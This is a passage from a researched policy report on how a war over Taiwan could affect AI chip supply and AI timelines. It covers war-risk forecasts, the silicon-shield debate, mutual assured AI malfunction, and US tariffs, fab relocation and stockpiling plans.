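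*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, includes the risk of war in its forecast. They listed ten things that would all have to happen for AI to transform the economy by 2043, such as very cheap computing and a huge expansion of chip production. They estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the ten estimates to get 0.4%. One of the ten was that no war, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, would derail progress, and they gave this a 70% chance.

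The war estimate has little effect on that result, since the other nine estimates alone multiply to about 0.6%. The usual objection to this method is that small errors in the same direction compound. If each of the ten estimates were ten percentage points higher, capped at 100%, the product would be 2.3%, nearly six times the original result.

The 70% is also hard to justify because a war can delay AI without preventing it by 2043. Suppose AI would otherwise be equally likely to arrive in any of the 20 years to 2043. A three-year delay would push it past the deadline only if it had been due in the last three years, which has a 15% chance. At 3% a year, there would be roughly a 43% chance of war before 2043. Multiplying the two gives about a 6% chance that war makes AI miss the deadline, compared with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' 30%. Their figure would make sense if a war set chipmaking back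 by a decade or more.

Most other forecasts extend a trend and assume no shock. Whitfill and colleagues, for example, allow for slower growth in computing power, but only the slowdown implied by OpenAI's spending plans.

### Which comes first

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war could start for reasons unrelated to AI before either government takes advanced AI seriously, though it does not predict one. China is building landing barges and practising with civilian ferries. Xi is in his seventies and may want to take Taiwan in his lifetime, or may think China's position will weaken as its growth slows and its population ages. According to the paper, forecasters may reasonably leave such shocks out of their models, but should say so and estimate how likely they are.

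The argument depends on AI taking long enough to develop that an unrelated war could come first. When many people expected a rapid takeoff around 2027, there was little time for that. The argument became stronger when some forecasters moved their estimates into the 2030s. In the version of the AI Futures Project's model that the post used, AI fully automates coding in 2031 and reaches superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond human experts, in 2034.

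Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, replied that the post was misleading about his own timelines. The author changed the wording to say that only some of the forecasters had medians in the 2030s, and conceded that anyone confident of superintelligence before 2030 should give the argument less weight. Another reader answered that the correction hardly mattered, because by that reader's figures the group's forecasters gave at most a 27% chance of automated coding by January 2028. A war in early 2027 would therefore still probably come before automated coding.

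Evidence from 2026 favours Kokotajlo's side. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic suggests that AI may arrive sooner, and US officials now expect the danger of an invasion to grow only from 2028. As an invented example, suppose the risk of war is 1% in 2027 and 5% in each later year. The chance of war is then 6% before a milestone at the end of 2028 and 19% before one at the end of 2031. If a war would delay either milestone by three years, the risk adds an average of two months to the first and seven to the second. This calculation ignores the possibility that AI progress could itself change the risk of war.

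The AI Futures Project's "all-things-considered" forecasts are meant to allow for whatever its models leave out, but they did not mention a conflict when the LessWrong post appeared. In his reply, Kokotajlo disputed the dates and did not address the omission.

McGuire and Ottinger estimate how much an invasion of Taiwan would raise the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, without counting any delay to AI. They estimate that it would add 0.6 percentage points of risk from AI and biological weapons, mainly because the United States and China would stop cooperating. They estimate another 0.9 points from nuclear war, based on a 37% chance of invasion, a 50% chance that the United States intervenes and a 5% chance that the fighting turns nuclear. The 37% comes from other forecasters. McGuire's own estimate is 25%, which would lower the nuclear figure to 0.6 points.

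The LessWrong author also worries that a war could make AI more dangerous even while slowing its development, because governments might move research into secret military projects with little room for safety work. A forecast of when AI arrives would not account for that danger.

### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast assumes that some condition holds, as in "AI will automate coding by 2031 if there is no war". An all-things-considered forecast accounts for every possibility, including war. Confusing the two can produce serious errors, as forecasts about Taiwan show.

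In June 2026, 19 Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Chinese invasion at 10% if China renounced the use of force, and at 41% if it did not. If China has a 5% chance of renouncing force, the overall chance of an invasion is 5% × 10% + 95% × 41%, or about 39%, so quoting only the 10% would understate the risk by a factor of four. The two figures also don't show that a promise from China would prevent an invasion, since a government willing to make the promise would probably already be less inclined to attack.

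In July 2025, Sentinel, a team that forecasts global risks, put the chance of an invasion by 2027 at 11.5% if Japan said it would not intervene, and at 22% if President Trump or the US defence secretary said the United States would not. Both estimates are conditional on such a statement, so neither gives the risk as it stood at the time.

A forecaster who starts from an AI trend that assumes no war can add the average delay from war once. If the forecast already allows for shocks, adding that delay would count war twice. Averaging the two kinds of forecast gives a date that is neither a peacetime estimate nor one that fully accounts for the risk of war. If a war closes Taiwan's fabs in 2029 and AI arrives late, that wouldn't test a forecast that assumed peace, but it would show that an all-things-considered forecast was wrong to give war no chance.

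## Whether dependence on Taiwan's chips deters war or invites it

The world's need for Taiwan's chips may make war either less or more likely. According to the "silicon shield" theory, that need protects the island, because an attack would hurt China badly and draw in the United States. The opposing argument is that China could attack to stop Taiwan's chip factories and so slow American AI. The shield seems more likely to deter an invasion meant to capture the factories than a blockade or quarantine meant to stop their exports.

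### How the shield is supposed to work

According to a 2026 paper in Domino Theory, an outlet that covers Taiwan, the journalist Craig Addison argued in 2000 that Taiwan had a "silicon shield" because the United States, Japan and Europe would not let China cut off the island's exports of computer hardware. Later versions of the argument add that China would also lose too much.

Xi and a few senior colleagues would decide whether China goes to war. They do not face competitive elections, so economic losses would restrain them mainly by threatening public order or the Communist Party's hold on power. Bloomberg Economics expects a war to shrink China's economy by 11% in the first year. China already has high youth unemployment, a troubled property market and nervous investors, and *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) lists these among Xi's reasons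 to avoid the risk.

The US president would decide whether to send forces, and Congress would have to fund a long war. No treaty obliges either to defend Taiwan, so the economic stakes could matter more than they would in South Korea. Without Taiwanese chips, many of the biggest American companies, from Apple to General Motors, would struggle to make anything, according to a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations. Their executives and investors, along with the AI companies, would press the government to restore supply.

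The shield could work even if China needed no Taiwanese chips at all, as long as its leaders expected the United States to fight for them. A simple sum shows where chips enter the decision:

benefit of attacking = T + A − L − (q × W)

T is the value to Beijing of controlling Taiwan, A is what it would gain by slowing American AI, and L is its economic loss. q is the probability that the United States fights, and W is the loss China would suffer from that fight. The sum leaves out the chance that the attack fails. The silicon shield raises L and q, while competition over AI raises A.

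Peace since 2000 is weak evidence that the silicon shield works, because China's military could not have taken Taiwan when Addison wrote. In February 2026 President Lai argued that the United States supported Taiwan before its chip industry became important. His deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, said he was "not a true believer in the silicon shield" and cited geography and democracy as older reasons to value the island.

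In November, by contrast, Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung called Taiwan an "indispensable" partner in America's AI ambitions. The State Department praised trade with Taiwan and TSMC's investment in Arizona in reply, according to Voice of America's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026). The published reply contains no promise to defend the island.

Some Americans oppose going to war over chips. *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (Goldstein, 2026) argues that protecting TSMC's fabs cannot justify fighting a nuclear-armed China close to its own coast. If a US president agreed, q would be low no matter how much American companies stood to lose. Taiwan is also developing drones, as *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield* (Campbell, 2026) describes. Drones would deter China more directly than chips, by making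 a landing more likely to fail.

### What research finds about trade and war

Studies generally find that trade makes war less likely. CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War* calls the evidence strong but accepts the economist Albert Hirschman's 1945 objection that when one country depends on another much more than the reverse, the less dependent country can use trade to coerce the other.

In the political scientist Dale Copeland's theory, the effect varies because trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue. A government that depends heavily on imports and expects to lose them may decide to fight sooner. Japan seized Indonesia's oil fields in the Second World War to secure a resource it could not reliably buy.

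*The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) argues that advanced chips differ from oil because a conqueror could not take the whole supply chain. TSMC's newest lines need American design software, Japanese chemicals, and ASML's lithography machines, which need German lasers and optics. If TSMC made everything it needed in Taiwan, China could capture the fabs and run them, so foreign suppliers help make an invasion unattractive. Pham and Scholten call this the "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers interlocked their shields.

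Their argument draws on *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), a peer-reviewed study of international crises. It used qualitative comparative analysis, which compares cases to find the combinations of conditions that go with an outcome, here whether a crisis escalated. The study found that trade within complex supply chains has generally favoured peace, and that bringing production home could make war more likely.

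The finding is useful but cannot settle the question for Taiwan, because few past crises involved anything like TSMC, and countries with shared supply chains may also have other reasons to avoid war. More importantly, dependence on Taiwan's chips deters an attacker who wants working fabs. If China wanted to deny chips to the United States, disabling the fabs would serve its purpose.

A more extreme proposal has the same weakness. Two scholars suggested in *Parameters*, the US Army War College's journal, that Taiwan should threaten to destroy its own fabs if China invaded, according to insideHPC's *Chip Geopolitics* (2022). This might deter a government that wanted the fabs, but a government that wanted them closed would find the threat reassuring.

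Trade may also deter large conflicts better than small ones. Gallea and Rohner's *Globalization mitigates the risk of conflict caused by strategic territory* (2021) finds that open trade lowers the risk of fighting over strategically valuable places. It also cites earlier work suggesting that open trade discourages the most severe civil wars but sometimes makes smaller conflicts more likely. Pham and Scholten accept that their mechanism works best against a full-scale war. It may therefore do less to prevent a quarantine, which could hold up accelerator shipments without much fighting.

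### China's position on chips

Chinese leaders present unification as a matter of history and sovereignty, and as part of the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", an aim much older than the AI boom. In May 2026, Chinese state media reported that Xi had warned Trump of conflict if the two countries mishandled Taiwan, which Xi called "the most important issue in China-U.S. relations". The Council on Foreign Relations concludes that Beijing would want Taiwan even if it brought no economic benefit.

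China's chip policy fits that view. Its regulators are considering a rule that would stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having advanced chips made at foreign foundries, including TSMC. A government planning to seize TSMC for its chips would have little reason to end its companies' reliance on TSMC.

Some Chinese commentators have treated Taiwan's fabs as a prize. In May 2022 Chen Wenling, a former chief economist of a think tank under China's main economic planning agency, said China should seize TSMC if the West imposed heavy sanctions. In late 2025, the day after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China's embassy posted that a Chinese satellite system could observe Hsinchu Science Park, where TSMC has its headquarters. The post was formally a warning to "separatist forces", but Domino Theory interpreted it as a threat to the chip supply. Neither statement shows that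 chips decide Chinese policy.

If China's leaders want unification regardless of chips, the silicon shield also deters them somewhat less, because they may accept losing the fabs to get Taiwan. The wider economic damage and the prospect of fighting the United States would remain as deterrents.

### AI as a reason to attack

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that AI could make Taiwan's chip industry a target instead of a deterrent. If China's leaders concluded that the United States was close to a decisive lead in AI, they could try to slow American progress by stopping Taiwan's chip output. They might also act early, because the United States will depend on Taiwan less once TSMC's American plants mature, which the two analysts do not expect before 2030. The Communist Party's congress in late 2027, which could be Xi's last as leader, falls in the same period.

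For this to lead to war, several things would have to be true.

**To go to war over AI chips, China's leaders would have to believe that a decisive AI lead is possible and near.** Powers-Riggs and Bresnick wrote in August 2025 that it was debatable whether Xi thinks so. China has put much of its effort into using AI in industry and robotics, and its leaders may think Americans exaggerate the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across many tasks. Progress in American laboratories has since sped up, which could change their minds. But Chinese models have improved too, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 appeared to narrow the gap in July 2026. Leaders who think they are catching up have less reason to risk a war. No public evidence shows which view China's leaders hold.

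**A stoppage would put China ahead only if it slowed the United States more than China.** The models described earlier suggest that losing Taiwan's output for two years would delay American progress by about 11 to 22 months. That is longer than the American lead, which most observers measure in months. But China would lose its foreign accelerators too, and on the earlier estimate the United States would still have about 4.5 times as much computing power after two years. An attack would therefore slow both countries without putting China ahead.

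**American export controls make it more plausible that China would lose less from a stoppage of Taiwan's chip supply than it once would have.** In November 2026 TSMC began suspending some advanced orders from Chinese customers, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026). New American rules generally require a licence for chips made on processes of 16 nanometres or below, which leaves most affected customers with older processes.

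China still gets some advanced chips with American permission. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US government approved sales to China of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD accelerators. Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments, and the number that arrived is unknown. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, and AMD's chip is faster, so full delivery would have added at least 879,000 H100 equivalents, about as much as Huawei's expected output for 2026. The risk of losing such sales gives China a reason not to attack, and the United States can weaken that deterrent by ending them.

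**The gain would have to outweigh the risk of war with the United States.** An open attack on the chip supply would give Washington a strong reason to intervene and to pool American developers' existing accelerators in one government project. A quarantine that let most trade through would carry less risk, so a government that mainly wanted to slow American AI would be more likely to choose it.

AI is therefore more plausible as an added motive for war, or an influence on its timing, than as the sole cause. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick themselves expect politics to remain the main factor. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American officials raise the risk by describing AI as a contest with a single winner. Chinese leaders who took that description literally would have more reason to fear losing.

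### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The attacks would escalate from covert sabotage and cyberattacks to physical strikes and wider hostilities. Each state would hold back because it would know that its rivals could wreck its project.

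One trigger they propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs develops the next generation of AI without human help. In a later defence of the theory, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that a powerful state could cut off supplies of the best AI hardware for months or even years, because its supply chains are so fragile. Taiwan is the obvious place for China to do that.

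A chip blockade would be a poor response to an intelligence recursion, however. The rival's existing accelerators would still run, and owners would keep installing recent deliveries for several months. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have a recursion taking months to years to produce superintelligence. If the recursion took only months, the blockade would come too late to matter much. To be effective, a blockade would have to begin well before any recursion, when China would have the least evidence that one was coming.

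Other critics doubt that the threats would work at all. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that foreign governments could not reliably tell when a rival had crossed the line, and that sabotage would only delay a project. Its author had not seen sabotage halt AI development in any of the tabletop exercises that inform the essay. The essay suggests drawing the line earlier, when a country makes advanced chips or concentrates them in data centres. These activities are easier to monitor, but a line drawn at chipmaking would put Taiwan's fabs at the centre of the dispute.

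*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learned to protect their projects from cyberattacks and other sabotage, states would have only missile threats left, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. A state in that position might find fabs and shipping easier to attack than well-defended data centres on its rival's territory.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates these dangers with or without MAIM. They want rivals to discuss their limits, allow inspections and begin with mild measures, so that warnings come before an attack. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise limits, because the United States deters cyberattacks on its power grid without saying exactly what would bring retaliation.

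Burdette and Demelash of RAND, an American research organisation, study what might tempt a government to strike before a rival's AI changed the balance of power. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they consider such a war much less likely than Hendrycks and colleagues do. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, recommend in *The AGI Rideout Strategy* making the American AI industry more resilient, so that the country could withstand shocks however AI develops. A more resilient chip supply would reduce what China could gain by cutting off Taiwan.

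### Whether moving fabs makes war more likely

Making the chip supply more resilient usually means producing more chips outside Taiwan, which could weaken the silicon shield. Pham and Scholten argue that a United States able to supply itself would be less willing to defend Taiwan. Domino Theory similarly argues that although China could not use captured fabs, relocation might make it easier for Americans to tolerate their loss. In polls, most Taiwanese say that moving production abroad weakens the shield, and more than 80% attribute TSMC's American investments to pressure from Washington.

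Relocation would also weaken a reason to attack. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect China to gain less from stopping Taiwan's fabs as plants elsewhere meet more of America's demand. In the sum above, relocation lowers both q, the chance that the United States fights, and A, the gain from slowing American AI.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that fighting the United States would do China 100 units of harm, and that moving chip production out of Taiwan cuts the chance of American intervention from 50% to 40%. The expected harm to China from attacking then falls by 10 units. If the move also cuts China's gain from slowing American AI from 15 units to 3, attacking becomes less attractive overall. If it cuts that gain from 5 units to 1, attacking becomes more attractive. Moving production therefore makes war less likely only if AI is an important motive for Beijing, and there is little evidence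 that it is.

The American stake could also grow as TSMC expands abroad. Goldstein fears that the company's plants in Arizona will tie the United States more closely to Taiwan, and compares the investment to a large bribe. Some American officials welcome closer integration, which they say makes Taiwan's industry an asset worth protecting. Both views assume that the Arizona plants will keep depending on Taiwan. Pham and Scholten accept a TSMC fab in Arizona for the same reason, but oppose copying the whole supply chain inside the United States.

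Most of the AI chip supply chain will stay in Taiwan for the rest of this decade. Trump has said he expects the United States to have half of chip manufacturing by the end of his term, but TSMC's chief financial officer expects most leading-edge production to remain in Taiwan for practical reasons, according to Domino Theory. Six Taiwanese companies control more than 90% of the world's AI server production. As long as accelerators need Taiwanese packaging, American logic fabs alone do little to reduce American dependence on Taiwan. Deterrence may become harder in the early 2030s, if American plants can both make and package their own chips. China would then gain less by stopping Taiwan's output, but it might also expect less American resistance to an attack made for political reasons.

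## What governments and companies are doing about the risk

Governments are putting most of their effort into moving chip factories to the United States, but this would save little chip output in a crisis before 2028. Stocks of fuel and memory could help sooner, but plans for them are small or unfinished. AI companies warn investors about the risk to Taiwan but still have almost all their accelerators made there.

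### Moving production to the United States

The United States first subsidised chip plants through the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided $39 billion in grants. In November 2024 the government finalised an award to TSMC of up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans for three fabs in Arizona, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase*. The grant covered about a tenth of the $65 billion that TSMC then planned to spend. *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* (Cytera, 2026) describes a shift since then from subsidising foundries to supporting a wider range of AI computing technology.

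President Trump has relied more on tariffs. In January 2026 he imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips on national security grounds. His proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, says that the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs, and that radar, missile guidance and power grids depend on chips. The tariff was the first of two phases, and broader tariffs could follow trade negotiations, with discounts for companies that invest in American production.

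The tariff's first phase barely affects AI. It exempts chips for American data centres, so $143.2 billion of processing units entered the country almost untaxed in the first half of 2026, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*. The technical limits may matter as much. The tariff covers only chips within two narrow ranges of processing speed and memory bandwidth, listed in Mondaq's *Presidential Action On Semiconductors And Critical Minerals Under Section 232*. The bandwidth ranges are 4,500 to 5,000 and 5,800 to 6,200 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's older H200, at 4,800, falls within the first, but Blackwell, at 8,000, appears to escape the tariff even without the exemption.

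Data-centre owners would need the exemption more if the second phase covered newer chips or whole servers. The Commerce Department owed the president an update on data-centre chips by 1 July but had published nothing by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). Stan cites a technology trade association's study, which estimates that ending the exemption would cost the American economy $90 billion a year and lead companies to cancel, delay or move abroad about $450 billion of planned capacity. The association's members would pay the tariff, so its estimates may be high. But if the tariff did slow data-centre construction, it would reduce American computing power in peacetime, even though the policy is meant to protect that power in a crisis.

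By 26 November the government had not announced the broader chip tariffs, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US*. Separate tariffs on 14 economies, proposed the day before, exempt chips, servers and most chipmaking equipment, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t*. Marketplace's *White House announces new tariffs on China, EU, and more* (2026) explains that those tariffs largely replace ones the Supreme Court struck down in February.

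#### The agreement with Taiwan

Taiwan has already negotiated its terms for the broader chip tariffs. In January 2026 it signed an agreement under which Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet*. Taiwan will provide at least another $250 billion in credit guarantees. In return, the United States capped its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15% and offered chipmakers duty-free quotas:

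- While a company builds an American plant, it can import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity.
- Once the plant is complete, the company can import 1.5 times its capacity.

Taiwan's cabinet says that chips above the quota will face a tariff of at most 15%, according to UDN's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*.

If the quota counts wafers, a company that builds a fab for 30,000 wafers a month (the planned size of TSMC's first Arizona fab) could import 75,000 wafers' worth of chips a month during construction and 45,000 afterwards. Even the smaller quota is more than the four main accelerator designers needed in 2025. The fact sheet also doesn't require companies to package chips in the United States to get the quota. The agreement therefore rewards companies for building fabs but gives them little reason to move CoWoS packaging, the step that Taiwan dominates most.

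#### TSMC's $265 billion

In July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion to its American plans, bringing the total to $265 billion for 12 fabs and packaging plants, according to the Commerce Department's NIST. At a groundbreaking ceremony in Arizona on 4 December, chief executive C.C. Wei appeared to announce another $100 billion, and Trump gave the total as $365 billion. TSMC later confirmed that the total was still $265 billion, according to The Standard's *TSMC chief announces $100 billion US investment*.

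The Commerce Department credits the trade agreement for the July increase, while Wei cited demand from American customers. The reason for the increase affects how much of the money TSMC will spend. Its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in July that the pace of construction would depend on demand, so a fall in AI spending could slow the programme regardless of tariffs.

The Trump administration wants domestic plants to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of its term in January 2029, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). Taiwan's government has called a 40% shift of its capacity "impossible". Jacobs's *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* estimates that current projects should raise American chip capacity by about 50% by 2030, but that the country would still make only about 10% of the world's chips.

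These measures would make little difference if Taiwan's output stopped in January 2027, the starting date in the worked estimate of chip supply. That estimate assumes that 5% of accelerator sales continue, leaving the world with 19% of its expected computing power after two years. American packaging plants could perhaps raise the surviving share of sales to 10% in 2028, which would leave 22%. Relocation would matter much more in the 2030s. If plants outside Taiwan could supply 30% of the world's accelerators by then, the same calculation leaves 40% of expected computing power after a two-year closure. Supplying that share would require American packaging and Korean memory as well as American fabs.

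### Pressure on Korean memory makers

The US government is also pressing Samsung and SK hynix to build plants in the United States. After the Arizona ceremony, Trump threatened companies without American plants with tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry (Lee, *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*, 2026). In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said that companies producing in the United States would not pay the coming chip tariffs (The Korea Times, *Lutnick*, 2026).

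SK hynix broke ground in August on its $4 billion HBM packaging plant in Indiana. Lee reports that the company now aims to begin mass production there in the second half of 2029, a year later than its earlier target. Even after it opens, the plant would save almost no output in a Korean war, because it will need DRAM dies from Korea.

US export controls have also undermined the US policy of relocating chip production. SK hynix's subsidiary Solidigm has cancelled two flash memory plants in New York State that would have cost about $45 billion. It had hoped to pay for them partly by expanding a plant in Dalian, China, but the US government did not grant export licences for the American equipment that Dalian needed. The cancellation does not affect the supply estimate, because accelerators do not depend on flash memory as they do on HBM.

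Support for Micron would do more to reduce the damage from a Korean war. Micron won about $6 billion in CHIPS Act grants for plants in Idaho and New York, and Japan has promised it up to 500 billion yen to expand in Hiroshima. In the worked estimate, how fast Micron expands makes a difference of up to 35 million H100e two years after the loss of Korean HBM.

### Stockpiles

A stockpile could help before the new plants open, but American proposals mostly concern military supplies and standard parts, not accelerators. Crow's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* proposed in 2025 that the Pentagon work out which chips it should store and run a pilot stockpile. *An “Open Foundational” Chip Design Standard and Buyers’ Group* (Newkirk, 2025) suggests basing a reserve on a common chip design, which would make the stored chips useful to more buyers.

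Critical minerals have had more attention than accelerators. Axios' *Bipartisan plan aims to create U.S. reserve for critical minerals* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in January 2026, that would create a national reserve overseen by a seven-member board and modelled partly on the American oil reserve. Minerals and oil keep their usefulness in storage much better than accelerators do. If accelerator sales grow 2.5-fold a year, a stock equal to three months of sales would cover only about five weeks of sales a year later. Its owner would also forgo the computing those chips could have done in a data centre.

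Components would be much cheaper to store. The table gives the estimated cost, in 2025 prices, of a three-month stock at the late-2026 sales rate, or about 11 million H100e. It also shows how much computing power the world would have at the end of 2028 if a crisis began in January 2027.

| Three-month stock | Rough cost | After loss of Korean HBM (million H100e) | After loss of Taiwanese output (million H100e) |
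|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99 | 62 |
| Finished accelerators | $190 billion | 110 | 73 |
| HBM | $27 billion | 110 | 62 |
| Logic dies | $6 billion | 99 | 62 |

HBM is the best part to stockpile against a Korean war, because Taiwan's packaging plants could turn it into accelerators. It would not help if Taiwan's supply were cut off, because the few remaining packaging plants would have more memory than they could use. Stockpiled logic dies would not help in either case, because logic would not be the scarcest part.

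An HBM stockpile would also go out of date, since Nvidia's Rubin chips cannot use the HBM3e used in Blackwell. To keep it current, a buyer would need to send the oldest stacks to the packaging plants each month and replace them with new ones. This would add little cost once the stockpile was full.

Filling the HBM stockpile would be the difficult part, because HBM is already scarce. Setting aside three months' supply in 2027 would cut that year's production by about 11 million H100e, as many as the stockpile would save in a war. A buyer who thought the yearly risk of a Korean war was about 1% would probably rather have the accelerators immediately. Stockpiling would make more sense after 2028, if new memory plants end the shortage.

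In July 2026 SEMI, the trade association whose members include SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, urged the White House to avoid "interventions that distort pricing or capacity decisions" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It instead recommended long-term purchase contracts and tax relief for buyers of consumer electronics. SEMI says memory makers already use long-term contracts to reserve supply for critical industries. These contracts help buyers who fear being outbid, but a contract with a Korean plant would not supply any memory if the plant closed.

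#### Fuel and helium in Taiwan

In April 2026 Cliff Hou, chairman of the Taiwan Semiconductor Industry Association and a senior vice-president at TSMC, asked the government for strategic reserves of natural gas and helium, according to VnEconomy's *Ngành chip Đài Loan kêu gọi tích trữ helium, LNG*. Taiwan had no strategic helium reserve. The association also backed restarting nuclear reactors, the first time Taiwan's chip industry had supported nuclear power.

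Taiwan is due to raise its legal minimum for gas reserves in 2027, but this would keep the fabs running only a few days longer in a blockade. Much larger reserves could prevent a long shutdown. If Taiwan had enough fuel, chemicals and HBM to keep working through a three-month blockade, its plants could store the finished accelerators and ship them when the ports reopened.

If reserves kept Taiwan's plants running through a three-month blockade, the world would have about 274 million H100e at the end of 2028, compared with 263 million if the plants stopped for three months and 332 million with no blockade. Most of the loss would remain because the blockade would also delay deliveries of new machines, so the plants would expand three months late. Reserves would help much more if they kept a short blockade from causing a year-long shutdown. In the worked estimate, reopening Taiwan's plants after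 12 months rather than after two years adds 72 million H100e.

### First claim on scarce chips

A law that directs chips to particular buyers can determine which AI projects keep growing, though it cannot increase the total supply. After a loss of Taiwanese output, factories elsewhere would still make about 4 million H100e in 2027. Half of that would be more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

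The Defense Production Act already lets the president make companies fill defence orders first. Washington could use it on TSMC's Arizona fabs and Amkor's future packaging plant, but not on factories in Taiwan or South Korea. Washington's control over the supply of accelerators will therefore grow as more production steps move to the United States.

Congress has considered giving American buyers priority in peacetime too. In October 2025 the Senate passed a measure so that they would not have to "wait in line behind China's tech giants" for AI chips, as Senator Elizabeth Warren put it, according to the Taipei Times, but Congress left it out of that year's final defence bill. In July 2026 a version of the AI Overwatch Act was added to the Senate's next defence bill, according to a news report republished by the Office of Senator Banks (2026). It would give Congress a say in chip exports to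 China and ban sales of chips as advanced as Blackwell for 18 months. Technology companies opposed it.

Researchers have a weaker claim to chips than the armed forces or large companies. CNAS argues that the chip shortage gives Washington more leverage and more reason to put every chip to its most valuable use. It also warns that rising costs could price scientists out. In a stoppage, a fixed share of existing data-centre time would help researchers more than priority for new chips, because few would be available.

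### Pax Silica and allied programmes

Pax Silica is an American-led declaration on securing the supply chain for AI. By April 2026 it had 14 signatories, including Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Qatar, according to the Stimson Center. The signatories control many of the inputs that Taiwan's fabs need, such as ASML's lithography machines and Qatar's helium. Taiwan has not signed, but in January 2026 it issued a joint statement with the United States supporting the declaration's principles.

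The Hormuz closure began the next month and showed the limits of the arrangement. Qatar had to halt helium production even though it was a member, and chipmakers got through the shortage by buying from other suppliers. China is a harder problem because it supplies almost all the world's gallium and germanium, metals used in some chips. Its germanium exports to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024. Stimson notes that Japan has spent 15 years reducing its dependence on Chinese rare earths. Pax Silica might speed up rebuilding after a war by coordinating orders for scarce machines, but it would not change the supply estimate for the first two years.

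Japan and South Korea are also paying for chip plants at home. Japan has promised up to 1.2 trillion yen for TSMC's two fabs in Kumamoto and is funding Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips. South Korea's planned south-western chipmaking region would put some memory production farther from North Korean rockets. According to Mondaq, both countries have also negotiated framework agreements with the United States that could reduce their exposure to chip tariffs in return for investment there. Because companies have a limited number of engineers, investing in the United States may compete with building at home.

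### Taiwan's limits on technology and exports

Taiwan restricts what its chipmakers can build abroad. In late 2025 officials described an "N-2" rule, under which overseas plants could use only processes at least two generations older than the newest in Taiwan. As long as 2-nanometre chips are the newest, the rule would allow the 5-nanometre family abroad but not 3-nanometre chips. TSMC would therefore need a newer generation in production in Taiwan before its second Arizona fab starts making 3-nanometre chips in 2027.

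The rule probably hurts AI companies less than it hurts phone makers, because phone chips usually move to new processes before accelerators do. Even without the rule, TSMC would develop its newest processes in Taiwan to keep them close to its researchers. Packaging limits the Arizona plants' usefulness to AI far more than the age of their processes does.

Taiwan also plans to add AI servers and advanced chips to its list of export-controlled goods, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*. Sending restricted hardware to China would then become a crime. Economy Minister Kung Ming-hsin described the plan in October 2026 and linked it to commitments in the trade agreement with the United States, but gave no starting date. The controls would leave slightly more accelerators for other buyers but would not increase production.

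### Defence plans

The 2025 US National Security Strategy attributes Taiwan's importance partly to its chip industry, but more to its position between north-east and south-east Asia. On that view, the United States would still have reason to defend Taiwan if chip production moved elsewhere.

Congress is paying more attention to weapons than to chip plants. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would let the Pentagon stockpile weapons for Taiwan, according to Taiwan News. The bill would also order a review of how delays in American arms sales to Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Philippines affect the region's defence.

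Storing weapons in Taiwan before a war makes sense because the island would be hard to resupply once one began. A stockpile could help prevent a war or prolong Taiwan's resistance, but by itself it would probably not keep gas tankers arriving and fabs running. In the CSIS blockade games, American munitions without American forces did not protect the ships bound for Taiwan.

### Why companies do not pay for a second source

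In the registration document for its share offering, filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that a conflict, blockade or natural disaster affecting Taiwan could severely disrupt the supply of advanced chips, and that efforts to build enough capacity elsewhere "remain in early stages", according to The Tribune. American companies must tell investors about such risks before selling shares, but disclosure does not oblige them to reduce the risks. Anthropic rents most of its computing power, so the companies that design and buy accelerators would have to arrange a second source of chips.

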